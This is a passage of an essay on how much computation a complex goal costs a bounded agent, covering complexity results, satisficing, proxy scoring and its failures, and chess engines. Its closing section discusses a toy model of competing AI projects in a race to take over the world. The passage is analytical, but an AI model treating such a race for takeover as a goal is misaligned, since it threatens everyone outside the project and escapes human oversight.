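| Work-bounded agents | In the total work | Depends on what the agent has stored |

One objection to bounded models is that their results depend on the machine. With a six-second deadline, the mail sorter's best program was the five-second procedure. On a machine twice as fast, the seven-second procedure would take 3.5 seconds and become the best. The amount of scoring in the best program could change in the same way, so a finding that a complex goal adds 5% to an agent's computation might hold on one machine but not on another.

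Finding the best program can also be harder than the problem the program is supposed to solve. Even after ordering the 40 networks by quality, a designer has $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) possible sequences to consider. Russell and Subramanian give a method that finds the best one in roughly 1.3 million steps. But they also report John Binder's proof that the number of queries can grow exponentially in the worst case if an algorithm can learn about the deadline only by querying its probability at one time after another. They expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to reach for a larger range of programs.

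This matters for complex goals because the designer may do the scoring that the finished program avoids, as happens when neural networks are trained on a reward. Measuring only the finished program's running time would leave out that work, but Sunehag's acquisition depth would include it.

Ideal models have the advantage of setting a clear limit. The perfectly rational agent is the same for every machine, and no program can have a higher expected utility in the same environments. The difference between its expected utility and that of the best program for a given machine is the total loss from limited computation. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that researchers should first work out what machines could do in principle, and Russell and Subramanian agree that this was probably right in the early days of AI. They suspect that designs based on the ideal are poor starting points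 for bounded agents, but admit that they haven't proved it.

This loss is harder to compare between two agents with different goals, because their utilities have no common unit. We could express each loss as a percentage of the ideal value if each scale had a sensible zero point. But the percentages would still measure each agent's success at its own goal rather than at the tasks both goals require.

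## Scoring an outcome and finding a good one: what complexity theory shows

Models of bounded agents can account for the time spent scoring outcomes, but they don't specify how much computation a given goal needs. Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and it can sometimes prove that no fast method exists. It treats scoring an outcome and finding a good one as different problems, and a goal can make either one hard without making the other hard.

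| | Good outcomes are easy to find | Good outcomes are hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes are quick to score | Set 20 machines to make the most paperclips | Find a file that SHA-512 turns into all zeros |
| Outcomes are slow to score exactly | Make paperclips, plus a constant that depends on solving chess | Pick 500 of 1,000 customers so that the shortest delivery route through them is as short as possible |

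Each of the 20 machines has two settings, and its output doesn't depend on the other machines. The agent can therefore choose the setting for one machine at a time, counting the paperclips made at each setting, for a total of 40 counts.

The file goal is a simpler version of Yudkowsky's goal about the quantum state of the universe. A program could also check that goal in one pass, given a digitised copy of the state. Even the file goal is hopeless, because a computer that had tested $10^{18}$ files a second since the Big Bang would have tried about $4\times10^{35}$ files, and it should expect to need roughly $3\times10^{118}$ times as many.

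For the goal with the constant, let $n(o)$ be the number of paperclips in outcome $o$, and let $c$ be 1 if White can force a win from the starting position in chess and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows $c$, so nobody can give the exact score of any outcome. But the expected utility of an action is

$$\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,(n(o)+c)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,n(o)+c$$

and $c$ is the same for every action. The agent can ignore it and make paperclips.

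Adding a constant to a utility function leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so one might object that $c$ was never part of the goal. This objection doesn't apply to the delivery firm, which does prefer shorter routes. Finding the shortest route through many stops is the travelling salesman problem, and no known method solves it quickly for every map. But if two lists of customers are identical except that one has an extra stop, the firm can choose the shorter list without working out either route. That list is at least as good, because the van could drive the longer list's best route and skip the extra stop. Picking the best 500 of 1,000 customers is much harder, because there are about $10^{299}$ possible selections and each has its own shortest route.

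An agent can't always avoid slow scoring in this way. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proves that an agent that can choose quickly and correctly between any two gambles can also score outcomes quickly, to a close approximation. Suppose we offer the firm a choice between a particular list of customers and a lottery ticket that gives the best possible list with probability ½ and the worst otherwise. If it takes the list, the list scores more than ½ on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. We can then offer a ticket with probability ¾, and so on. Each choice halves the range the score could lie in, so twenty choices give the score to within about one part in a million. The paperclip agent can make these choices without solving chess, because $c$ cancels out when we put its scores on this scale.

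### Goals that take too long to score

For some goals, scoring an outcome takes a long time whatever program the agent uses. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, the theorem is that computers can solve more problems if they have more time.

An agent might have a goal that concerns the program on a certain disk. The outcome scores 0 if that program, run on its own text, answers "yes" within $n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the text, and 1 otherwise. The agent can find the score by running the program and watching what happens, which takes somewhat more than $n^2$ steps.

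No program can get every score right within $n^2$ steps. Suppose one could, answering "yes" for a score of 1 and "no" for a score of 0, and suppose that program is on the disk. If it answers "yes" about itself, the outcome scores 0, and if it answers "no", the outcome scores 1, so it is wrong in both cases. The same argument works for $n^3$ or $2^n$ steps, so for any ordinary time limit there are computable goals that no agent can always score correctly within it.

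Yet the agent can easily achieve this goal by writing a program that immediately answers "no", which guarantees a score of 1. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an agent with a slow scoring rule will do badly. Nobody has shown that judging how people's lives go involves a problem of this kind.

### Goals about a sequence of events

Researchers in automated planning have studied how planning time grows as a goal gets longer. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) defines "goal complexity" as this growth when the world stays fixed and only the goal changes. These researchers usually write goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, a robot's goal might be to eventually deliver every parcel and never enter the kitchen with wet wheels.

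A program can easily check whether one finished history satisfies such a goal by starting at the last step and working backwards. For example, "eventually the parcel arrives" is true at a given step if the parcel arrives then, or if the same statement is true at the next step. With a goal of 100 parts and a history of 1,000 steps, the program makes about 100,000 small checks, and doubling the length of the goal doubles that number.

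Finding a policy can take far longer when the agent can't predict how the world will respond to its actions. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) proves that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal, so the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially, roughly like $2^{2^n}$ for a goal of size $n$. That expression is 65,536 when $n$ is 4 and about $1.8\times10^{19}$ when $n$ is 6. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) finds the same growth for goals about finite histories, even if the agent only has to do its best when it can't guarantee success.

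The growth comes from the number of pasts that the agent needs to tell apart, because the standard planning method turns the goal into a machine with a separate state for each one. For example, a robot guarding a gate might have to report at the end of the day whether the last visitor's badge number had already appeared that day. If badge numbers have ten bits, there are 1,024 of them, so the robot might have seen any of $2^{1024}$ (about $10^{308}$) sets of numbers, and the machine needs a state for each set. Adding one bit to the badges makes the goal only slightly longer to write but squares the number of sets.

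The robot can do this job easily, because 1,024 bits are enough to record the numbers it has seen. The job becomes hard when a planner has to work out in advance what to do in every possible situation. Checking a system against every history it might produce is also harder than checking one history. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) describes this problem as PSPACE-complete, which means a program can solve it with a moderate amount of memory but may, as far as anyone knows, need exponential time.

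A long goal isn't necessarily hard to plan for. If the robot only has to reach a state that meets some condition, *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* finds that planning time grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the condition's length. Difficulty also depends on the language the goal is written in. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) considers goals that refer only to the past, such as "the parcel has arrived and the wheels have never been wet in the kitchen". In an unpredictable world, planning for these goals takes singly rather than doubly exponential time. A planner can track them by updating a true-or-false value for each part of the goal at every step. But a goal that is short in one language may be much longer in the other.

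The time hierarchy theorem implies that every planning method's running time must grow doubly exponentially for some goals in the harder language. It might still grow more slowly in a particular world, because this kind of proof only has to show that planning is that hard in one world.

### Choosing what to buy

Choosing can be hard even when nothing is uncertain. In *The complexity of the consumer problem*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) consider a shopper who wants devices that together let her make calls, send email, play music and so on. Each product has a price and meets some of her needs. Her utility is 1 if her purchases meet every need and 0 otherwise.

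Gilboa and colleagues point out that deciding whether she can afford a utility of 1 is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for all. Nobody has found such a method. Camara cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed the conjecture that none exists, known as P ≠ NP.

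The shopper's problem is harder than the paperclip problem because the value of one product depends on which needs the others already meet. The number of possible bundles doesn't by itself make the problem hard. Fifty products give $2^{50}$ bundles, about $10^{15}$, but the 20 paperclip machines also had over a million combinations of settings, and the agent needed only 40 counts.

The result also holds for utility functions that meet the usual assumptions of consumer theory. Suppose products 1 and 2 can make calls, 2 and 3 can send email, and 1 and 3 can play music. If $x_i$ is the number of product $i$ that she buys, her utility could be

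$$u(x)=(x_1+x_2)(x_2+x_3)(x_1+x_3)$$

Each bracket counts the products that meet one need, so the score is zero if any need is unmet. Any single product scores 0, and any two different products score at least 1. With hundreds of needs and products, a computer could still score a bundle easily, but it might take far too long to find an affordable bundle with a positive score.

Gilboa and colleagues use the example of John, who buys a latte and a newspaper every morning and believes he can't afford a car at $99 a month. Mary points out that he could afford it if he gave up his morning treat, and he decides to buy the car. He already had all the facts but had never considered giving up the treat to pay for the car. An agent whose goal makes outcomes easy to score but good ones hard to find could likewise benefit from solutions that others find.

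It matters that the shopper gets her utility function as a formula. If she had a table with the score of every bundle, she could find the best one by reading through it once, although a table for 50 products would have $10^{15}$ entries. It also matters that the problem covers all such formulas, because some are trivial to maximise, for instance if she wants only as much of product 1 as possible.

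*Complexity and economics* (2011) proves that if a consumer's behaviour fits some utility function, it also fits one that is easy to maximise within every budget. An economist who sees only her purchases can therefore never prove that her utility function is hard to maximise. But if it is hard, her purchases may be far from the best by her own standard.

### Preferences that allow quick choices

Camara asks which utility functions an agent could maximise quickly in every case. The agent makes many decisions at once, each with its own list of options, and every option is a gamble on the same random event. A way of choosing is tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the options' description.

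Suppose a wheel has three equal sectors numbered 1 to 3, and the agent takes one ticket from each of two boxes. In box A, one ticket pays if the wheel stops on 1, and the other pays on 2 or 3. In box B, one ticket pays on 1 or 2, and the other pays on 3. The agent has no use for more than one prize, so its utility is 1 if at least one ticket pays and 0 otherwise. The best pair is "2 or 3" with "1 or 2", one of which always pays. Every other pair has a two-in-three chance of a prize.

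With 50 boxes there would be $2^{50}$ combinations. Camara shows that a quick method for finding the best ticket in every game of this kind would also solve MAX 2-SAT, a logic problem that has no polynomial-time method if P ≠ NP. The task in MAX 2-SAT is to make as many conditions as possible true from a list such as "A or B" and "not A or B". In the corresponding game, each box represents a statement, such as A, that can be true or false, and each sector of the wheel represents a condition. A ticket pays in the sectors whose conditions it makes true, so the best tickets satisfy the most conditions.

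The game becomes easy if the agent values every prize separately. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when all the tickets depend on the same wheel:

$$E[u_1(X_1)+\dots+u_n(X_n)]=E[u_1(X_1)]+\dots+E[u_n(X_n)]$$

The agent can take the best ticket from each box without thinking about the others.

Camara's first theorem applies to agents that treat the payoffs from different decisions as interchangeable. If P ≠ NP, such an agent can tractably maximise expected utility only if its utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision. An investor who cares only about total income meets this condition only if they are indifferent to risk, because a cautious investor has to consider which investments might fail together.

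If the payoffs aren't interchangeable, some interactions between choices are manageable. In one of Camara's examples, a person decides where to live and what to buy. Snow boots are worth more to her in Chicago than in Los Angeles, but within either city their value doesn't depend on how much petrol she buys. She can work out the best purchases for each city one at a time, then compare the cities. With ten cities and 50 yes-or-no purchases, this takes about 1,000 evaluations, instead of about $10^{16}$ to check every combination.

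Camara calls the general condition Hadwiger separability. It depends on a graph with a point for each decision and a line between any two decisions whose payoffs interact. Deleting points and merging joined ones can reduce this graph to one in which every point is joined to every other. The utility function meets the condition if the number of points in the largest such graph grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. The proof that no other utility functions are tractable relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

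These theorems help identify which moral goals would be hard to plan for. Suppose each decision affects one person's welfare, and the agent that judges lives treats everyone alike. It can tractably maximise total welfare, even for eight billion people. It can also give extra weight to people who are badly off, as long as each person's weight depends only on their own welfare. But if it cares about gaps in welfare between people, everyone's welfare interacts with everyone else's, and the first theorem rules out a tractable method that maximises its utility in every case. Real policies affect many people at once, which can make even total welfare hard to maximise.

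### Typical cases and good-enough answers

Most of these hardness results are about the worst case. Computers have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of stops, although no known method is quick for every map. Camara imagines a method that takes one minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. The worst-case standard counts it as taking a year, but a sensible agent could run it for a minute and, if it hadn't finished, settle for a worse option.

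The theorems also describe how computing time grows across many possible decisions. They place no limit on any single decision, since an agent could have the right answer to it stored in memory. A polynomial-time method can also be impractical. One that took $n^{100}$ steps would count as tractable but would be too slow to use.

An agent may also find a good option quickly when it can't find the best. Camara considers a greedy method, which makes one decision at a time and assumes that later decisions will yield nothing. If more is never worse and extra gains are worth less and less, this method achieves at least half of the highest possible expected utility. In the game with two boxes, it takes "2 or 3" first and then "1 or 2", and these make the best pair.

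For some goals, such as maximising the square root of total income, a bounded agent does better if it doesn't behave like a utility maximiser. Camara proves, under another widely held conjecture, that if an agent's choices are tractable and always fit some continuous utility function, its guaranteed share of the best possible payoff falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The greedy agent still gets at least half, but no continuous utility function fits its choices. Orderly choices can therefore be a sign of poor performance in a bounded agent with a goal like this, whereas Taylor expected more intelligent agents to have more orderly preferences.

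*NP-hardness in preference elicitation* (MacIver, 2018) describes a simpler case. With invented amounts, an agent can take $10 for certain or a bet that pays $30 if a hard puzzle has any answer. If it can't solve the puzzle, it might reasonably take the $10. If someone then adds a bet that pays $20 if a particular answer is correct, the agent can quickly check that answer. If the answer is correct, the agent should take the $30 bet. The new option has changed its choice between the other two, which could never happen to an agent with unlimited computation.

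None of this makes the hash goal easier, because cryptographers design hash functions to be hard to reverse in typical cases too. The agent could settle for a file whose scrambled version starts with many zeros, but each extra zero doubles the number of files it should expect to try. A billion tries would get it about 30 zeros out of 512, and a million times as many tries would add only about 20 more.

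### Measuring intelligence after subtracting the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a definition of intelligence that accounts for the complexity of the agent's goal. She wanted to know whether we could tell from an agent's behaviour alone that it was pursuing a goal. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because there is always one that rewards exactly what the agent does, so finding such a function isn't enough to show that the agent has a goal.

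Kosoy's solution is to require the behaviour to be more complex than the goal that explains it. Let $\pi$ be a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history of actions and observations. The policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a utility function $U$ and a set of initial beliefs $\zeta$ for which every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well satisfies

$$C(\pi')\ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+C(U)+g$$

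The complexity $C$ is a weighted sum of a program's length, its memory use and the logarithm of its running time. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)$ measures how far the beliefs $\zeta$ depart from a standard starting point $\zeta_0$ that favours simple worlds. It prevents us from explaining the behaviour with contrived beliefs, such as the belief that any other action would lead to disaster.

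Suppose the rules of a puzzle have a complexity of 200 bits and its only solution is 500 bits long, with no shortcut for finding it. A policy could store the solution, which takes 500 bits, or try all $2^{500}$ possibilities, which also counts as about 500 bits because the measure uses the logarithm of time. If the beliefs add nothing, a policy that produces the solution has a $g$ of about 300. But if the utility function were "score 1 for this exact answer", it would contain the 500-bit solution, and $g$ would be about zero.

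So $g$ can be large only when solving a problem takes much more than stating it and checking answers. A program that scores a proposed answer to the puzzle has to check only that answer, but a program that finds the right answer may have to check $2^{500}$ of them if it has no shortcut. We subtract $C(U)$ so that the agent gets no credit for complexity it merely copies from its goal. This doesn't penalise complex goals as such, because $g$ stays the same if the goal and every equally successful policy each become 1,000 bits more complex.

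Kosoy's measure scores an agent on its success at its own goal, so we can't use it to find how much a complex goal slows the agent down at shared work such as metallurgy. An agent that wants an all-zero hash but never finds one gets no credit under that goal, because it does no better than a machine that does nothing. But the definition also lets us try other goals. If the agent has built an enormous computing industry, "acquire computing power" may explain its behaviour well and give it a high score.

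### Less intelligent, or facing a harder problem

An agent that fails to find a file with an all-zero hash isn't necessarily less intelligent than one that succeeds in making paperclips. If the two exchanged goals, the first could make plenty of paperclips and the second would fail to find the file. The hash agent fails because its problem is harder, and strong orthogonality makes an exception for the tractability of the goal itself for the same reason.

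The hash agent would also have a good reason to excel at metallurgy, since better metals would help it build more computers and try more files. Some agents with hopeless goals would have no such reason. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants the number of apples on a table to be even and odd at the same time. No action can improve its chances, so it has no reason to do metallurgy or anything else, however capable it is.

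It is more plausible to call an agent less intelligent when the hard part of its goal affects work that both agents have to do. Suppose the agent that judges lives wants to run a furnace, but its goal includes a long rule about who may hear the noise, at what times and after which warnings. If the rule affects only the choice of site, the agent can choose the site separately and then plan the smelting as fast as the paperclip agent. If every step of the smelting changes what the rule permits next, the agent has to consider both together, so on equal hardware it will plan the smelting more slowly or less well. By the test of shared work it is less capable, although it is also solving a harder smelting problem than the paperclip agent.

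## How well an agent can do without computing its utility function in full

An agent whose utility function is slow to compute doesn't have to compute it in full for every option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) argued that there was no evidence that people do, or even can, carry out the calculations of standard decision theory in complicated situations. He proposed simpler procedures that people often seem to use.

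### Settling for a good option

Simon's first simplification reduces all scores to two, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The agent looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and takes it, without working out how much better one satisfactory outcome is than another. For example, someone selling a house might count any offer of at least $15,000 as satisfactory.

The two-valued score rates $16,000 and $25,000 the same if both are satisfactory, even though $25,000 is better. Simon's defense is that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before she hears the next. The score may also be a fair approximation if extra money matters less to her the more she gets.

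This simplification also reduces the forecasting required, because the agent needs detailed forecasts only for actions that might lead to a satisfactory outcome. Simon tried such a procedure on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ sequences, and he had to examine fewer than 100. The player only has to notice when a position becomes clearly won, lost or drawn, which takes less subtle judgement than rating every position on a scale. The method works only if a good share of the winning positions are *clearly* winning.

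The earlier model of an agent choosing a power station shows roughly how much such an agent loses. With the complex goal, the agent could compare 100,000 designs, and the best had an expected value of 4.38 standard deviations above the mean. If the agent instead takes the first design it finds in the top thousandth, it looks at about 1,000 designs on average, and its choice has an expected value of about 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. It loses about one standard deviation of value and does about 99% less computation.

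To do this, the agent has to know roughly how good a design it can expect to find. If it insisted on one six standard deviations above the mean, only about one design in a billion would pass, and it would almost certainly use up its budget and find nothing. Simon's procedure doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists. He suggests that an agent's standard, or aspiration level, falls when satisfactory options are hard to find and rises when they are easy. A more persistent agent would widen its search before lowering its standard.

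An agent with enough information can calculate the best standard. Simon shows that the seller should accept any offer above the price she can expect if she waits. Suppose she gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and has to accept the last one. The last offer averages $15,000, so on the second day she should hold out for $15,000. Her expected price from the second day onwards is then $16,250, which is the least she should accept on the first day. To calculate this, she needs to know the odds of every later offer. Simon thinks a seller who doesn't know them will start high and adjust her price as the offers come in.

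His second simplification is for goals with several parts. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without having a common unit for them. Simon sets a minimum for each part and counts a job as satisfactory if it meets them all. The agent never has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth, and it can reject a job as soon as the job fails one minimum. If there are four minimums and each independently rules out half the jobs, the agent checks fewer than two per job on average.

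However, this rule can't rank two jobs that both pass, and it rejects a job with a superb salary because the climate is slightly disappointing. The agent that judges lives could save a lot of computation by setting minimum standards for health and freedom instead of weighing one against the other. But it would then see no reason to improve a life that already met those standards, so its goal would be cruder than the one it started with.

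### Comparing options only where they differ

To choose the better of two options, an agent only needs to know which has the higher score, and it can often find that out much sooner, without computing either score in full. Anything that is the same under both options cancels out. The agent can stop once one option is so far ahead that the remaining differences can't change the result.

Suppose the agent that judges lives must choose between a northern and a southern site for a power station, which affects people in ten districts. The sites differ by at most 10 points in each district. The agent examines six districts and finds that the northern site leads by 9, 8, 6, 9, 5 and 8 points, a total of 45. The other four districts could reduce this lead by at most 40, so the agent can choose the northern site without examining them. It would usually finish sooner if it started with the districts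 where the sites could differ most.

The saving can be larger when an agent is looking for the best of many options, because most will be clearly worse than the best so far and the agent can stop scoring them early. Suppose the agent in the model can reject 99% of designs after a tenth of the scoring. Its average scoring time falls from 9,100 steps to about 990, so it can compare about 530,000 designs instead of 100,000. The expected value of the best design rises from 4.38 to about 4.73. The agent with the simple goal got 4.86, so stopping early closes almost three quarters of the gap between them.

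Chess programs have long used a reliable form of early stopping called alpha-beta pruning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a safe way to cut any line of play that is provably worse than another. Suppose a program playing White has found a move that keeps the game level. If it then finds that a second move lets Black win White's queen for nothing, it can drop that move without examining Black's other replies. With ten moves available at each of six turns, the program may have to score only 1,999 of the million final positions to find the best move, provided it examines the strongest moves first.

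When outcomes are uncertain, the agent has to compare averages over many imagined futures. It can use fewer futures if it imagines both options in the same ones, with the same weather and elections. Suppose total welfare varies between futures with a standard deviation of 100 points, and the two options differ by 5 points on average. If the agent imagines separate futures for each option, it needs about 3,200 for each to reduce the typical error in the difference to 2.5 points. If the two totals have a correlation of 0.99 when the future is shared, 32 shared futures are enough.

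An agent comparing two options can safely stop early only if it can put an upper limit on how much the parts it hasn't examined could matter. If one of those parts could outweigh everything else, the agent has to examine it. It also has to examine both options equally closely, or an option whose drawbacks it hasn't reached yet will look better than it is. The comparison also doesn't produce a score that the agent can store and use to judge later options. Comparisons between nearly equal options take the longest, but the agent can reasonably give up on them early because a wrong choice does little harm.

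### Choosing by a proxy

An agent that uses a proxy accepts scores that are sometimes wrong. It can build one by predicting and scoring a sample of outcomes exactly, then fitting a quick formula or a neural network to the results. In the model, a sample of 100,000 outcomes would take a billion steps, the budget for one decision. The agent could then use the proxy in every later decision of the same kind.

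How well the agent does depends on the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true utility. If $r$ is 1, the proxy ranks every option correctly, and if $r$ is 0, it is useless. Suppose the true utility $U$ and the proxy score $S$ each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and are related by

$$U = rS+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a normally distributed error that is independent of $S$ and averages zero. If the agent takes the option with the highest proxy score out of $N$, the error still averages zero, so the expected utility is

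$$E[U]=r\,E[\max(S_1,\dots,S_N)]$$

If the proxy takes 100 steps instead of 9,100, the agent can rate a million designs in the time it would take to score 100,000 exactly. It can then expect $4.86r$ from the proxy, compared with 4.38 from exact scoring, so the proxy does better if $r$ is above about 0.9. That is a demanding standard, since a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 accounts for 81% of the variation in true utility.

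The agent can do much better by using the proxy only to draw up a shortlist. Scoring the proxy's top 1,000 designs exactly takes another 9.1 million steps, less than 1% of the budget. The table gives the expected utility of the chosen design under each method. An agent that scored 100,000 designs exactly, without a proxy, would get an expected utility of 4.4.

| Correlation between proxy and true utility | Take the design with the top proxy score | Score the top 1,000 exactly and take the best |
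|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |

If the agent uses the proxy to make a shortlist and then scores the shortlist exactly, even a correlation of 0.5 is enough to beat exact scoring of 100,000 designs. The proxy only has to rank a very good design in the top thousandth, since exact scoring then picks it out. With a correlation of 0.9, the best of the million designs reaches the shortlist more than 99% of the time.

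A shortlist can also reduce the computation needed for forecasting, which may be where a complex goal adds the most. The agent can screen designs with rough forecasts and make detailed forecasts only for the shortlist. If a detailed forecast takes 14,400 steps, as in the example of the finer simulation grid, a thousand take 1.4% of the budget. In that example, making a detailed forecast for every design cut the number of options by 93%. Where a fair proxy exists, a complex goal might therefore add only 2% or 3% to the agent's computation, less than the 5% Yudkowsky supposed.

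### When a proxy misleads

This calculation assumes that the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, with almost no very large ones. Suppose instead that the proxy is exactly right for nearly every design, but a fault adds 20 points to its score for one design in 10,000, whatever the design's quality. The correlation is still 0.98, so the formula predicts an expected utility of 4.77. But a million designs include about 100 with the fault, and the proxy ranks these above all the others. The agent picks the best of those 100, which has an expected utility of only about 2.5.

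If a proxy's errors follow a Pareto distribution, searching more options can make the result worse, because the top score depends more and more on the error and the expected utility of the chosen design falls back towards the average. But if a few inventions have hundreds of times the true utility of the rest, a proxy with modest errors will rarely miss them.

Shortlisting works well despite the faulty scores. The 100 faulty designs fill a tenth of the shortlist, but exact scoring identifies them, and the agent still finds a design worth about 4.86.

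It helps less when the top of the list lies outside the range where the proxy was accurate. Suppose the agent rates power stations by their output, measured in standard deviations from the average. True utility equals output up to 3, but each further unit reduces utility by 4, because the biggest stations flood inhabited valleys. Only one design in 740 has an output above 3, so an agent that tested its proxy on 500 random designs would have about an even chance of finding no errors.

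Among a million designs, the one with the highest output would have an output of about 4.86 and a utility of about −4.4, far worse than a typical random design. Scoring the top 1,000 exactly would help only partly, because they are all past the turning point. The best of them has a utility of about 2.6, although designs with a utility of almost 3 lie just below the cut-off. The agent could find these by also scoring some designs further down the list, and could use the results to correct its proxy.

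Both problems get worse as the agent searches more widely, because a wider search finds more unusual options. So an agent that gets faster hardware can't safely use all the added computing power to search with its old proxy. It may have to use some for more exact scoring, so the overhead of a complex goal doesn't necessarily shrink towards zero as the agent grows.

### The record in computer chess

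Chess programmers have spent decades deciding how much computation to use in scoring each position. Their experience is evidence about whether slow estimates of unfinished positions are worth the time, but not about complex final goals, because a program can recognise a win instantly.

Silver and colleagues describe how Stockfish, the program that won a major computer chess championship in 2016, estimated how good a position was. It added up weighted features that experts had chosen, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. This proxy was accurate only in quiet positions, where no captures or checks were pending, so Stockfish played out the captures before scoring a position.

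AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind, used a neural network instead. It learned by playing against itself, with each finished game scored −1, 0 or 1 according to the rules. For any position, the network estimated the expected result and which moves were worth examining. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, with a minute per move, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

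The two programs ran on different hardware, so these speeds don't reflect equal amounts of computation. AlphaZero used four of Google's specialised AI chips, while Stockfish used 64 threads on ordinary processors. AlphaZero had also already done a great deal of computation during training, which used 5,000 chips to generate games and another 64 to train its network on about 2.9 billion positions.

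In a longer match that followed, AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish roughly 60 million (DeepMind, 2018). AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, according to the chess news site chess24. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reported that AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and fell behind only with a thirtieth. With a tenth of the time, it examined about 10,000 times fewer positions than Stockfish.

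Stockfish's programmers then adopted slower scoring themselves. In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* presented a neural network designed to run efficiently on ordinary processors. A typical move changes only part of the network's calculation, so the program updates that part and reuses the rest. Even so, the chess site Lichess found that the program examined only 2.25 million positions with the network in the time it took to examine 4 million without it. The version with the network still scored 63% of the points in 60,000 test games against the version without it.

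The proxy formula helps explain why this could happen. The expected result is proportional to the proxy's accuracy $r$, but it rises very slowly with the number of options $N$. At a million options, halving $N$ lowers the expected result by only about 3%, so a small gain in accuracy can make up for it. Chess positions are not independent draws, so the formula is only a rough guide to chess.

Stockfish's programmers also tried using quick scores for easy positions and slow scores for the rest. At one time, Stockfish used its older, quicker handcrafted evaluation when one side was far ahead in material. This worked poorly for fortresses, which are defensive arrangements that the side with more material can't break. Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses* describes a change that used the slower network when the stronger side seemed to be making no progress. Stockfish 16.1 later dropped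 the handcrafted evaluation and added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions.

Stockfish's programmers removed the small network in May 2026. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026), Stockfish seemed to have misjudged a fortress in one test game because the difference in material was so large that the small network scored every position. Without that network, the program ran about 2.5% slower and did very slightly worse, winning 99,181 and losing 99,760 of 387,000 games. The programmer who made the change had expected a slowdown of that size to weaken play more, and inferred that the small network's poorer scores had also been weakening it. The change also left the programmers with only one kind of network to maintain.

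Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) describes a more direct test of the value of slow scoring, from August 2026, in which a new network gave better scores than the old one but was a little slower. In fast games the new network did slightly worse, with 97,403 wins and 98,082 losses. Its slowness was probably to blame, because it passed the same kind of test when the testers measured thinking time in positions examined instead of seconds. In the slowest games it did slightly better, with 18,989 wins and 18,641 losses. So the more time a program has, the more it can gain from accurate scoring, at least for small differences like these.

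Stockfish, the current leading chess engine, combines wide search with learned scores. Its developers report that it consistently takes first place in engine championships. Version 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, and version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over it. The developers trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong network from Leela, another chess program.

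Chess programmers can produce training data on this scale because the exact score of a finished game is known immediately. An agent that judges lives would have to work out each exact score before its proxy could learn from it. If judging one outcome properly took an hour, a million training examples would take 114 years.

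## When a small loss of efficiency matters: competition and self-modification

With a good proxy, a complex goal might add only a few percent to an agent's computation. That would make little difference to an agent working alone, but it could matter more if the agent has rivals, or if it can edit its own goal to avoid the extra computation.

### A race between two projects

After Christiano rejected the 95% standard in favour of efficiency that approaches 100%, Yudkowsky asked in the Arbital comments of December 2015 whether the missing 5% would make any difference. He suggested that an agent pursuing human values at 95% efficiency, against rivals with equal technology, should be at no disadvantage in colonising other galaxies or in a sudden race to take over the world, and at little disadvantage in a slower race. Christiano (2015) replied that the loss sounded "regrettable but certainly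 not catastrophic".

He supported this with a toy model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and one standard deviation is a factor of 2. A lucky project might therefore be twice as productive as a typical one, and an unlucky project half as productive. If one project has a 5% handicap and the luck of the two is independent, its chance of leading is

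$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.95}{\sqrt2\,\ln 2}\right)=\Phi(-0.052)\approx 0.48$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Luck varies so much more than 5% that the handicap barely shows.

Christiano added that the handicap matters more if luck averages out over time, or if productivity varies less. Suppose the race has many rounds with fresh luck in each, and the winner is the project with the higher average log productivity. The chances are then:

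| Race | Chance that the handicapped project wins |
|---|---|
| One round | 48% |
| One round, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.1 | 35% |
| 10 rounds | 43% |
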